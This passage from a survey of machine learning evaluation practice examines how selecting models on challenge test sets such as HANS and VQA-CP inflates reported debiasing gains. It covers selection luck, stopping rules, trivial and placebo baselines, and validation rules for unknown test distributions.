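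Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues cite this precedent and also tune debiased focal loss on HANS, trying five values of $\gamma$. They report scores with and without this tuning. Rajič and colleagues later reprint both scores but measure the gains against their own baseline, which is higher, so the gains look smaller.

| Debiased focal loss | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | Gain over original baseline (61.9%) | Gain over Rajič and colleagues' baseline (64.8%) |
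|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, $\gamma = 2$ | 83.95 | 69.26 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| Tuned on HANS, $\gamma = 3$ | 82.76 | 71.95 | 10.1 | 7.2 |

Tuning adds 2.7 points with either baseline and lowers the MNLI score by 1.2 points. The original paper's introduction and conclusion report the untuned gain of 7.4 points.

Rajič and colleagues cite both of these papers when they explain that they, too, select on HANS. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) instead set their hyperparameters using training data alone. Their bias-only model is a copy of BERT trained briefly on a small sample, on the theory that models learn shortcuts first. They searched 20 combinations of sample size and number of passes for a model that got 60% to 70% of the remaining training examples right and made over 90% of its predictions with a confidence above 0.9. For MNLI, they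 settled on 2,000 examples and three passes.

Reweighting with this model raised BERT's average HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 68.6%, close to the 69.2% that Clark and colleagues got with features designed for HANS. Utama and colleagues tried three mitigations, each in two versions, and all six raised accuracy by at least 5.3 points. This is good evidence that gains of this size do not require tuning on HANS.

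*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* made three debiased versions of MNLI and picked one by development accuracy for a further experiment with product of experts. This was the augmented version, which keeps all the original data. It gained 8.2 points on HANS, compared with 13.3 for the best filtered version. Choosing without HANS thus seems to have reduced the gain by about 5 points, although with five runs each the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 12. The paper's introduction reports the larger gain, "up to 13.3pp" on syntactic biases.

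For product of experts, the same researchers searched 42 combinations of two hyperparameters and listed the best one separately for each evaluation set, including HANS. Scores in one row of their results can therefore come from models with different hyperparameters.

### The luckiest of many results

Selecting on the test set does harm in two ways. The simpler one is that the best of many results is partly lucky. Suppose researchers try $k$ settings that are all equally good, with scores that vary around the same mean $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $s$. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best one is expected to be

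$$\mu + c_k\,s, \qquad c_k = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The integral adds up the cases in which one result lands at $x$ and the other $k-1$ fall below it.

| Settings tried | $c_k$ | Expected lead of the best over the average, if $s$ is 2 points |
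|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 42 | 2.18 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

With 20 equally good settings, the best one still looks 3.7 points better than average by chance. Averaging each setting over $m$ runs divides the standard deviation $s$ by $\sqrt{m}$. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report averages over four runs, and their tuned model had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If they averaged each of the five settings over four runs, luck would account for about 0.8 of the 2.7 points that tuning added.

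Picking the best result also favors methods whose scores vary more. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, the product-of-experts scores come from single runs, so their spread is unknown. If their spread matched that of the scores without product of experts (2.6 points on the original data and 5.9 on the augmented data), the best of 42 equally good settings would exceed the average by 5.6 points on the original data and 12.9 on the augmented data. The augmented data would then gain about 7 points over the original data from selection alone, more than the 5.3-point advantage the paper reports.

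Researchers can remove this kind of luck by training the chosen setting again with new seeds and reporting only the new runs.

### Learning how the test set differs

New runs don't remove the other harm, which is that a setting can score higher on HANS every time because it suits the mix of labels there. In MNLI, 89% of the pairs that fit the overlap rule are entailed (2,158 of 2,419), compared with half of the pairs in HANS. Researchers who compare settings on HANS therefore learn roughly how much less often a model should answer "entailment" on such pairs.

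In the last row of the focal loss table, where $\gamma$ is 10, the bias has flipped and the model mostly answers "non-entailment". On the lexical overlap examples, it got 15% of the entailed pairs and 90% of the non-entailed ones right. Its overall score of 56.2% is still 4 points above ordinary training, so someone who saw only that number would take it for a mild improvement. The flip was almost complete in InferSent, an older model that Rajič and colleagues also trained. Its accuracy on lexical overlap pairs rose from 1% to nearly 100% for non-entailed pairs and fell from 99% to nearly zero for entailed ones, while its overall HANS score changed by less than a point.

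The best setting depends on the proportion of entailed pairs in the test set. The next table shows what BERT's overall accuracy on HANS would be with other proportions, calculated from its accuracy on the two halves of the dataset.

| Share of entailed pairs | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 5$ | $\gamma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89%, as in MNLI | 89.4 | 85.0 | 27.6 |
| 50%, as in HANS | 52.2 | 59.5 | 56.2 |
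| 10% | 14.3 | 33.6 | 85.4 |

Each of the three models ranks first in one row. The model with the value of 5 ranks first on HANS partly because HANS was designed to have equal numbers of entailment and non-entailment examples.

With $\gamma$ at 5, the model's answers distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs better than they do after ordinary training. Its accuracies on the two halves add up to 119%, compared with 104% for ordinary training and 100% for any model that ignores the sentences, however often it gives each answer. But the model could improve in this way without understanding the sentences better. Suppose the ordinary model gives entailed pairs a 0.99 probability of entailment and non-entailed pairs 0.90. It answers "entailment" every time, and a change that lowers all these probabilities could make some of its answers on non-entailed pairs correct.

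A similar trade-off appears in Ravuru and Srivastava's more recent test of LEACE, a method that erases information about a chosen feature from a model's internal representations. BERT's overall HANS score rose from 52.4% to 57.3%, but its accuracy on the entailed half fell from nearly 100% with ordinary training to 72%.

Keeping validation and test examples separate does not solve this problem if both come from the challenge distribution. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested their methods on a range of other language inference datasets. They adjusted the strength of the mitigation for each one, mostly using that dataset's own validation data, because they said the datasets contain different amounts of the bias. This let the mitigated models adapt to each dataset, while ordinary training had no setting to adjust. Utama and colleagues ran a similar test on four datasets without adjusting anything,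 which is closer to how a model would meet new data.

### A stopping rule that decides the outcome

The focal loss results so far used early stopping. Rajič and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out MNLI examples. They then noticed that HANS scores were better later in training and repeated the comparison without early stopping. The table gives HANS accuracy with standard deviations over five runs, and the intervals use the same formula as before.

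| Stopping rule | Ordinary training (%) | Best focal loss (%) | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on held-out MNLI | 52.2 ± 1.0 | 59.5 ± 3.2 ($\gamma = 5$) | 7.3 | 3.9 to 10.8 |
| No early stopping | 64.8 ± 1.0 | 65.2 ± 0.8 ($\gamma = 0.5$) | 0.5 | −0.8 to 1.8 |

Longer training alone raised the ordinary model's HANS score by 12.6 points, far more than focal loss did under either rule. It changed the MNLI score by only 0.3 points, so the in-distribution score would hardly have revealed the effect. A paper that reported only the first row could claim a gain from focal loss well beyond seed variance, and more seeds would confirm it. The second row suggests that focal loss mostly compensated for stopping training too early.

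Rajič and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend other methods. They also admit that they could not justify the longer training with their validation data. They therefore dropped early stopping based on test scores, even though doing so made the mitigation look worse.

Researchers can avoid that decision by fixing the number of passes in advance, but they still have to choose the number. Min and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three passes because earlier studies had done so, and they mention that training for more than ten significantly improves HANS scores in all their settings. A gain over a baseline trained for three passes may therefore be one that longer training would also have produced.

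Comparisons between papers are especially vulnerable to this. Rajič and colleagues list a gain of 6.4 points for one version of product of experts, which is the gain over another paper's baseline of 61.5%. Over their own baseline, the gain would be 3.1 points. *DBR* (2025), which proposes a mitigation based on masking suspicious words, compares its results with those of earlier methods. Three of the earlier methods' HANS scores are identical to those in Utama and colleagues' table, and a fourth matches Clark and colleagues' figure for Learned-Mixin, so the comparison probably combines different training set-ups. The better version of DBR scores 68.6%, and five of the earlier methods are within half a point of that. These differences are too small to rank the methods when a stopping rule can move the baseline by 12.6 points.

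### Is it fair if everyone tunes on the test set?

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues say they tuned on HANS to provide "a fair comparison" with work that had done the same. The argument is that, without a validation set, the absolute scores may be too high, but the ranking of the methods is still fair if all get the same advantage.

Their own comparison did not meet that condition. They report that their best result beats Clark and colleagues by 2.8 points, but this compares tuned debiased focal loss with untuned reweighting. Reweighting is debiased focal loss with $\gamma$ set to 1, one of the five values they tried. Without tuning, the two methods were 0.07 points apart.

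Equal treatment is also hard to define when one method has 42 combinations to search and another has none. Ordinary training usually counts as having none, but researchers can choose when to stop it. In the focal loss experiment, giving the baseline the stopping rule that suited it on HANS removed almost all of the gain.

Another objection is that if researchers may use labeled HANS examples to choose a model, the baseline should be allowed to train on such examples. Rajič and colleagues added examples from the separate HANS training set to MNLI. With 100 of them, ordinary BERT scored 60.8% on HANS with early stopping, slightly more than the best focal loss model had reached without them, although the standard deviation was 6 points. With 1,000 examples, about a quarter of a percent of the training data, it scored 94.2%. A focal loss model with $\gamma = 5$ trained on the same data scored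 only 67.6%. Training on HANS partly teaches a model the templates, so the 94% score is weak evidence of how well it understands language. But it shows how much labeled examples from the test distribution can help, and a method tuned on them can no longer be said to work without them.

The defense still supports a weaker claim, that a score tuned on the test set can show what a method can reach when someone supplies the right setting. Clark and colleagues present their penalty in roughly this way, saying that it can have a large effect if future work finds a proper way to tune it.

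### Selection in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still differ in how they select models. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) does not name a validation set or a rule for choosing settings. Its method blends the internal representation of a training example that fits a shortcut with that of an example that has the same label but does not fit the shortcut. BERT's HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 75.6%, averaged over five runs.

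The researchers used HANS itself to compare four ways of drawing the blending ratio and six ways of identifying the examples that fit a shortcut. Their main results use the option that did best in each comparison. They don't say whether they chose these options before or after seeing the HANS scores.

Luck can't explain the 13-point gain. The standard deviation was 0.7 points, so even the best of 100 equally good settings would beat their average by only 1.8 points. The six ways of identifying examples differed by at most 0.8 points. The blending ratio mattered much more. Korakakis and colleagues report that accuracy dropped drastically with the other three ratios, so part of the gain may depend on finding the ratio that suits HANS. But the method also raised minority-group accuracy on toxic comments from 63.5% to 73.9%, which would be surprising if it only suited HANS.

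Other recent work keeps HANS out of model selection. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses 750 MNLI examples for development and HANS only for testing. It doesn't propose a mitigation, so there was less reason to tune for a high score. *Peel, Don't Whack*, which proposes a mitigation, trains BERT for three passes, always takes the last checkpoint and holds out 3,000 MNLI pairs for the checks its method needs. Under these rules, its method raised HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 62.3%, while a product of experts designed for the known bias reached 69.8%.

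The success of that product of experts suggests that researchers can also build knowledge of the test set into the mitigation itself, which no rule about checkpoints would prevent. For Adversarial SQuAD, Clark and colleagues built one bias-only model that scores sentences by the words they share with the question. They built a second that ignores pronouns and numbers, because they knew that the misleading sentences never repeat the question's pronouns or numbers. Their best method scored 48.3 with the first model and 51.8 with the second.

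## Can a method without better understanding score well on a challenge set?

Clark and colleagues raised their score on a reading test by building a fact about its misleading sentences into their method. In visual question answering, facts about the test set can be enough on their own to get a high score. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that doesn't use the picture, yet beat every published method in the comparison on two types of question.

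### How VQA-CP reverses the usual answers

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it, and picks an answer from a list of a thousand or more. The first few words of the question are an artifact, because they often predict the answer. In the standard dataset, VQA v2, a method that always gives the most common training answer for each of 65 question prefixes, such as "what sport" or "how many", scores 32.1%.

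Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built a challenge set called VQA-CP, for "changing priors", on which this shortcut fails. They pooled the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and grouped them by prefix and answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" share a group if both answers are "white", while a question about a black dog belongs to another group. They assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set, choosing the groups so that nearly all the words in the test questions also occur in training. The training set has about 438,000 questions and the test set about 220,000.

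Keeping the groups whole makes the training and test answer distributions roughly the inverse of each other. If the "no" questions with a certain prefix are in the training set and the "yes" questions are in the test set, the usual training answer is nearly always wrong at test time. Giving the most common training answer for each prefix still scores 8.8% on VQA-CP, because each question has ten human answers and people disagree. It would score zero if the annotators always agreed.

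Real models also did much worse on VQA-CP. The winner of a 2016 visual question answering competition scored 59.7% on VQA v2 and 36.3% on VQA-CP. Such a drop is good evidence that a model relied on the prefix. A later rise in its VQA-CP score is weaker evidence that it has started to use the picture, since a model can also score higher by avoiding whatever answer was common in training.

### Three practices behind the published scores

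Teney and colleagues found that almost all published methods exploited the known construction of VQA-CP. One used the prefix labels that Agrawal and colleagues had used to divide the data. More often, researchers trained a bias-only model on the questions and discouraged the main model from matching its predictions. On most data this would only make the main model rely less on the usual answers, but on VQA-CP it also makes the model more likely to answer correctly.

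Almost all methods also used the test set for model selection, because VQA-CP has no validation set. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, explain that it is hard to give more than two splits different answer distributions because yes/no questions have only two answers. They held out some training data to decide when to stop training. As with HANS, selecting on held-out training data would favor too weak a mitigation, while selecting on the test set favors any setting that pushes a model away from the usual answers, even if nobody knows about the inversion.

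The remaining practice is that researchers usually measured in-distribution accuracy by training a new copy of the model on VQA v2. That dataset pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. A method that works by reversing a lopsided answer distribution has little to reverse there, so it barely lowers accuracy. The copy trained on VQA-CP may do much worse on data like its training data, but nobody tests it on such data.

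In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) later checked 16 methods for these practices. They judged that 14 relied on the known construction, 14 selected on the test set and 15 retrained to measure in-distribution accuracy. The second count may be slightly low because it excludes Grand and Belinkov's method, which Teney and colleagues cite as an example of researchers using the test set despite recognizing the risk.

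### Guessing without the picture

To show how much these practices can achieve, Teney and colleagues built several methods that nobody should want to use. The simplest draws a random answer according to how often each answer followed the question's prefix in training. An inverted version makes the rare answers common. If $n_t(k)$ is the number of training questions with prefix $t$ and answer $k$, it chooses answer $k$ with probability

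$$q_t(k) = \frac{1/n_t(k)}{\sum_j 1/n_t(j)}$$

where the sum covers answers seen with that prefix. With two answers, this swaps their probabilities, so 90% "no" and 10% "yes" become 10% and 90%. With three answers that make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the training questions, the rarest gets a probability of 69%. Very rare answers would dominate, so the researchers dropped those below a threshold. This left "yes", "no", the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and 1,100 other answers.

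Another method starts from UpDn, a standard model that does use the picture, and forbids the answer UpDn ranks highest. The table shows accuracy in percent. The in-distribution columns use 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training set, so all the scores in a row come from the same trained model. The two rows above Learned-Mixin +H add a regularizer to UpDn, which is an extra loss term with strength $\lambda$.

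| Method | All, in-distribution | All, test | Yes/no, in-distribution | Yes/no, test | Number, test | Other, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 37.6 | 10.4 | 70.1 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.4 | 31.8 | 55.4 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| UpDn, ordinary training | 64.7 | 38.8 | 79.5 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 30.9 | 40.6 | 44.1 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
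| UpDn, random images, $\lambda = 5$ | 59.3 | 51.2 | 70.7 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 |
| UpDn, random images, $\lambda = 12$ | 54.2 | 55.4 | 64.2 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
| Learned-Mixin +H, as published | – | 52.0 | – | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |

Inverted guessing answers 83.3% of the yes/no questions and 49.3% of the number questions correctly, while the best published methods in the comparison reached 72.8% and 31.1%. Inverted guessing uses no information about what a picture contains, so a high score on these questions doesn't prove that a model can interpret pictures.

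Masking the top answer raises yes/no accuracy on the test set from 43.0% to 82.4% and lowers it on in-distribution data from 79.5% to 44.1%. Masking excludes the model's top answer without changing its understanding of images, so it helps where that answer is usually wrong and hurts where it is usually right. The original and masked scores can add up to more than 100% because the scoring gives credit to more than one answer when annotators disagree, and because each result comes from the training epoch that did best on the test set. Teney and colleagues deliberately chose epochs this way as part of the demonstration.

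### One regularizer with two best settings

The random-image regularizer is closer to the published methods. During training it shows the model each question twice, once with the right picture and once with a picture from another question. The loss for the second case is the probability $\tilde p_i(y_i)$ that the model gives to the correct answer $y_i$ despite having the wrong picture:

$$L = \sum_i \left( L_i^{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\,\tilde p_i(y_i) \right)$$

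A model that answers from the question alone will give the correct answer a high probability even with the wrong picture, and the extra term penalizes this. The idea is reasonable, since a model could lower the loss by relying more on the picture. On VQA-CP, however, it could also lower the loss by learning to give common answers less probability.

The best strength depends on which questions are scored. Overall test accuracy is highest when $\lambda$ is 12, but accuracy on "other" questions, those whose answer is not yes, no or a number, is highest when $\lambda$ is 5. Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 12 increases overall test accuracy by 4.2 points but lowers accuracy on "other" questions by 1.8 points and in-distribution accuracy by 5.0 points.

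The scores in the table imply that the test set is about 29% yes/no questions, 15% number questions and 56% "other" questions. Multiplying each type's gain over ordinary UpDn by its share of the test set gives its contribution to the overall gain, in percentage points.

| Method | Overall gain | From yes/no | From number | From other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, $\lambda = 5$ | 12.3 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
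| Random images, $\lambda = 12$ | 16.6 | 11.9 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 13.2 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

At the setting with the best overall score, almost none of the gain comes from the questions that make up more than half of the test set. Clark and colleagues' Learned-Mixin +H does somewhat better on them, but about seven eighths of its gain also comes from types on which random guessing scores higher. (Its gain here differs a little from the one they published because the baseline is Teney and colleagues' own.)

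Retraining on VQA v2 hides much of the loss in in-distribution accuracy. With $\lambda$ at 12, overall in-distribution accuracy falls by 10.5 points when the same model is evaluated on both tests, but by only 2.7 points when a new copy is trained on VQA v2. Even with retraining, masking the top answer lowers yes/no accuracy on VQA v2 from 77.7% to 48.2%.

### Why "other" questions are harder to game

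Ruling out "no" on a yes/no question leaves only "yes", but a question about color still has many possible answers after "white" is ruled out, and the prefix gives little help in choosing among them. Inverted guessing therefore gets almost none of the "other" questions right, and masking the top answer cuts UpDn's accuracy on them from 44.0% to 22.3%.

Teney and colleagues recommend that researchers analyze only the "other" questions when they use VQA-CP. A score over all question types is easy to inflate, since a simple classifier can recognize the type of more than 99% of questions. Researchers could send the yes/no and number questions to the inverted guesser and the rest to a trained model. If that model matched the regularizer's best result on "other" questions, the combination would score about 58% overall, 6 points more than Learned-Mixin +H, without using the picture for 44% of the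 questions.

There seem to be real but smaller improvements on "other" questions. When Teney and colleagues trained on these questions alone, the regularizer raised test accuracy from 46.0% to 48.0% but lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2.3 points. Two earlier methods by members of the same team gained 1.4 and 3.2 points on the test set, and each also gained more than a point in-distribution. Gains on both kinds of data are more convincing than a gain on one and a loss on the other, because simply reversing the answers could not improve both.

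None of these results includes a standard deviation, and one of the paper's NeurIPS 2020 reviewers asked for significance tests. The omission hardly matters for a 40-point jump on yes/no questions, but a gain of 1 or 2 points could come from variation between seeds. Teney and colleagues themselves advise averaging over several seeds when gains are small. They also recommend tuning baselines as carefully as the new method, testing the same trained model in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and checking that a regularizer's effect grows with its strength.

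### Giving a method the wrong information

Trivial baselines show that a high score is possible without better understanding, but not how a particular method got its score. Researchers can investigate that with a placebo control, which keeps everything in the method except the ingredient that is supposed to make it work.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, did this with two methods, HINT and SCR. Both try to make a model base its answers on the right part of the picture. They use human attention maps or written explanations to decide which regions matter, then measure how strongly the model's answer depends on each region. HINT penalizes a model whose ranking of the regions differs from the human ranking. SCR penalizes a model if the correct answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one.

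The researchers kept the training procedure but replaced the human importance scores with placebos. One placebo changed each score $s$ to $1 - s$, which trained the model to rely on the parts of the image with low human scores. Two others used random scores, one fixed at the start and the other redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives percent accuracy on the VQA-CP test set, with overall figures averaged over five runs.

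| Regions the model learned to use | HINT, all | HINT, yes/no | HINT, other | SCR, all | SCR, yes/no | SCR, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary UpDn) | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 |

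HINT scores 8.1 points higher than ordinary training, and SCR scores 9.0 points higher. The placebos gain almost exactly as much, so the overall improvement can't depend on showing the model the right regions. Shrestha and colleagues found no significant difference between the real and placebo versions. The two versions were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

They argue that both methods work by making the model fit its training data less closely, so that it gives the usual answers less often. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. As a check, they designed a loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether right or wrong. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, the model reached 48.9% accuracy on the test set without using any information about regions.

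The placebos also keep other features of the original method that could explain the gain. Teney and colleagues noticed that the answers to questions with human attention maps happen to be distributed more like those in the test set. A placebo trained on the same questions would share this advantage. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the zeroing loss did about as well on a random sample of questions.

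The results by question type are less damaging to SCR than the overall score. On "other" questions, SCR scored 48.0% with relevant regions and 45.1% with random ones. The random version made up for this on yes/no questions, where it led by 4.4 points. Correct information about the picture may have helped a little on the questions that are hardest to game, although relevant regions gained only 0.8 points over ordinary training.

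Shrestha and colleagues also checked whether the models relied on the relevant regions. For about 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the region that most affected the answer was not among the three most relevant ones. These percentages were still the lowest among the versions of each method, so the real cues did change which regions the models relied on, but the change didn't show up in the overall test score.

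### Removing random parts of an image classifier

A more recent placebo gives a different result. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) split a trained image classifier's internal activity into "concepts", directions that often correspond to something visible, such as water or feathers. They treat a concept as a biased shortcut if correcting missed examples of a class tends to switch it on and correcting false alarms tends to switch it off. They then remove these concepts without retraining the model. Their placebo removes the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

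They tested this on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the Waterbirds training images, the background matches the type of bird. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Dataset and measure | Original model (%) | Suspected biases removed (%) | Random concepts removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, overall accuracy | 82.1 ± 0.3 | 86.4 ± 1.7 | 84.8 ± 1.4 |
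| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 45.9 ± 1.5 | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 43.7 ± 8.5 |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 43.4 ± 2.5 | 53.8 ± 4.1 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |

On Waterbirds, random removal didn't help the worst group, so the 17.9-point gain depends on choosing the right concepts. But random removal did raise overall accuracy by 2.7 points, more than half of the 4.3-point gain from the real method.

The CelebA result is less certain than the Waterbirds result. Vitry and colleagues describe the ± figures as standard errors, but ten accuracies with that mean can't have a standard error of 17.9, so the figures are probably standard deviations. If so, the 95% interval for the difference between the method and its placebo, random removal, is about 14 to 26 points on Waterbirds and −4 to 21 points on CelebA. The effect of random removal varied so much on CelebA that ten runs can't rule out that it helps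 as much as the method.

A method can also beat a placebo and still make the model worse. Vitry and colleagues also tried their method on handwritten digits whose color predicts the label. When they looked for biases in data with the same color pattern as the training set, removing the suspected concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 23.0%, while random removal, the placebo, lowered it to 11.1%. Comparing a method with ordinary training shows whether it helps, while comparing it with a placebo tests the explanation for why it helps.

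### Replies and later practice

Some of the strongest support for the criticism came from researchers whose own methods it covered. Dancette, Cadène and Cord helped create RUBi, one of the methods that Teney and colleagues examined, and then worked with Teney on a new test. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021), they trained RUBi and six other mitigations on VQA v2 and tested them on questions where simple rules based on words and objects give the wrong answer. One such rule is to answer "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket.

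RUBi had gained 4.5 points on VQA-CP in their experiments, but it lost 1.7 points on these questions. The random-image regularizer did best of the seven mitigations, gaining 0.5 points. Dancette and colleagues concluded that the methods might be exploiting the shift between the two halves of VQA-CP. The test is somewhat unfavorable to the methods, since VQA v2 has less of the bias they were designed to remove and the questions target a different kind of shortcut. But it does show that a gain on VQA-CP is weak evidence that a method reduces reliance on shortcuts that combine words and pictures.

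Si and colleagues likewise marked one of their own earlier methods as affected by all three practices. They also showed that choosing models on the test set can reverse a result. SSL, a mitigation that trains on mismatched questions and pictures, had gained 16 points on VQA-CP. On a new collection of shifted test sets, it beat ordinary UpDn by 0.2 points when the researchers chose models on those sets, but lost by 1.2 points when they chose them on in-distribution validation data.

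Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend training models to use the right image regions. They argue that earlier evaluations wrongly assumed that the image features contain the information needed to answer the question. When they corrected this, the methods became much more effective. If the relevant region is badly represented, even a correct cue may not help the model much, which could be one reason placebos worked as well as real cues. The older gains still aren't evidence that the models used the right regions, but the approach may work under better conditions.

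Researchers still use VQA-CP and have only partly changed how they use it. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) calls it a rigorous testing ground because its answers are deliberately skewed, which is the same property that inverted guessing exploits. The paper also reports results on the standard VQA datasets, but VQA-CP's training questions overlap with VQA v2's validation questions, so a fair test on that validation set normally requires retraining. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) still treats drops on VQA-CP as a direct measure of shortcut learning. *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias* (2026) also analyzes a rebalanced version and separates counting questions from the rest, which is closer to what Teney and colleagues recommended than reporting a single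 overall score.

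## How can a model be chosen when the test distribution is unknown?

Researchers who keep the test set out of model selection must choose hyperparameters and checkpoints using other data. The distribution of that data is called the tuning distribution, and choosing one means guessing how the test data will differ from the training data. The table lists the main selection rules and the guess behind each.

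| Choose the model with the highest | Extra information needed | What has to be true of the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on held-out training data | None | It resembles the training data |
| Average accuracy on training domains left out in turn | Training data from several labeled domains | It differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from each other |
| Worst-group accuracy | Group labels on the validation set | Its hardest group is one of the labeled groups |
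| Worst-class accuracy | None | The groups that do badly belong to a class that does badly |
| Accuracy on validation examples that contradict a known bias | A description of the bias | It breaks the same bias |
| Accuracy on validation examples that a biased model finds hard | None | The hard examples are the ones that contradict the bias |
| Accuracy on a sample of the test distribution | Labeled test data | Nothing, but the test distribution is no longer unknown |

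### The cost of in-distribution validation

Machine learning practitioners usually choose the model with the highest average accuracy on held-out training data. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this choice can hurt performance. Its mitigation method, JTT, briefly trains an ordinary model, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and then trains a second model that gives those examples more weight. Many of the mistakes come from groups where the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set but 19% of the collected mistakes.

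Like JTT, two other methods in the comparison do not need group labels for training. CVaR DRO focuses on the examples with the highest loss, and Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one. The researchers tuned all three methods twice, once for average accuracy and once for worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set in percent.

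| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |
| Ordinary training | – | 72.6 | – | 47.2 |

Tuning for average accuracy lowers JTT's worst-group accuracy by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. All three mitigations also do worse than ordinary training when tuned this way, although ordinary training had the advantage of being tuned for worst-group accuracy.

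Choosing models by average accuracy tended to select longer training and a weaker penalty on large parameters. These settings undo the mitigation because they let a model fit its training data more closely, and methods that reweight examples work badly when the fit is too close.

### Validation with several training domains

If the training data come from several sources, researchers can use the differences between them to choose a model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three rules for selecting image classifiers that were trained on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and tested on a domain not in the training data.

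Training-domain validation holds out a fifth of each training domain, pools the held-out data and picks the model with the highest accuracy on it. This is in-distribution validation applied to several domains.

Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates testing on an unknown distribution by holding out each training domain in turn. With four training domains, researchers train four models with the same hyperparameters, each without one of the domains, and test each model on the domain left out of its training. They repeat this for every hyperparameter setting, choose the setting with the highest average score, and retrain on all four domains. This takes several times as much computation as training one model per setting, and each trial model is trained on less varied data than the final one.

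Test-domain validation chooses a model using labeled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark methods. To limit the advantage this data gives, they evaluated each of 20 hyperparameter settings on the test domain only once, at the last checkpoint.

For the 2021 version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 models to compare ordinary training with thirteen alternatives on seven datasets. They repeated everything three times, including the random hyperparameter search, so their error bars also include variation from the search. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the methods. CORAL makes the internal features of different domains statistically similar, and IRM is meant to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. In Colored MNIST, the link between a digit's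 color and its label changes from domain to domain.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training, seven datasets | CORAL, seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 66.6 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2 | 65.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Test-domain (oracle) | 68.7 | 69.2 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

The paper's best-known finding is that no method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one point on average. This holds for the first and last rows. Under leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL leads by 1.8 points, but the researchers found no statistically significant improvement over ordinary training. They also point out that many methods have settings at which they behave like ordinary training, so they can easily match it.

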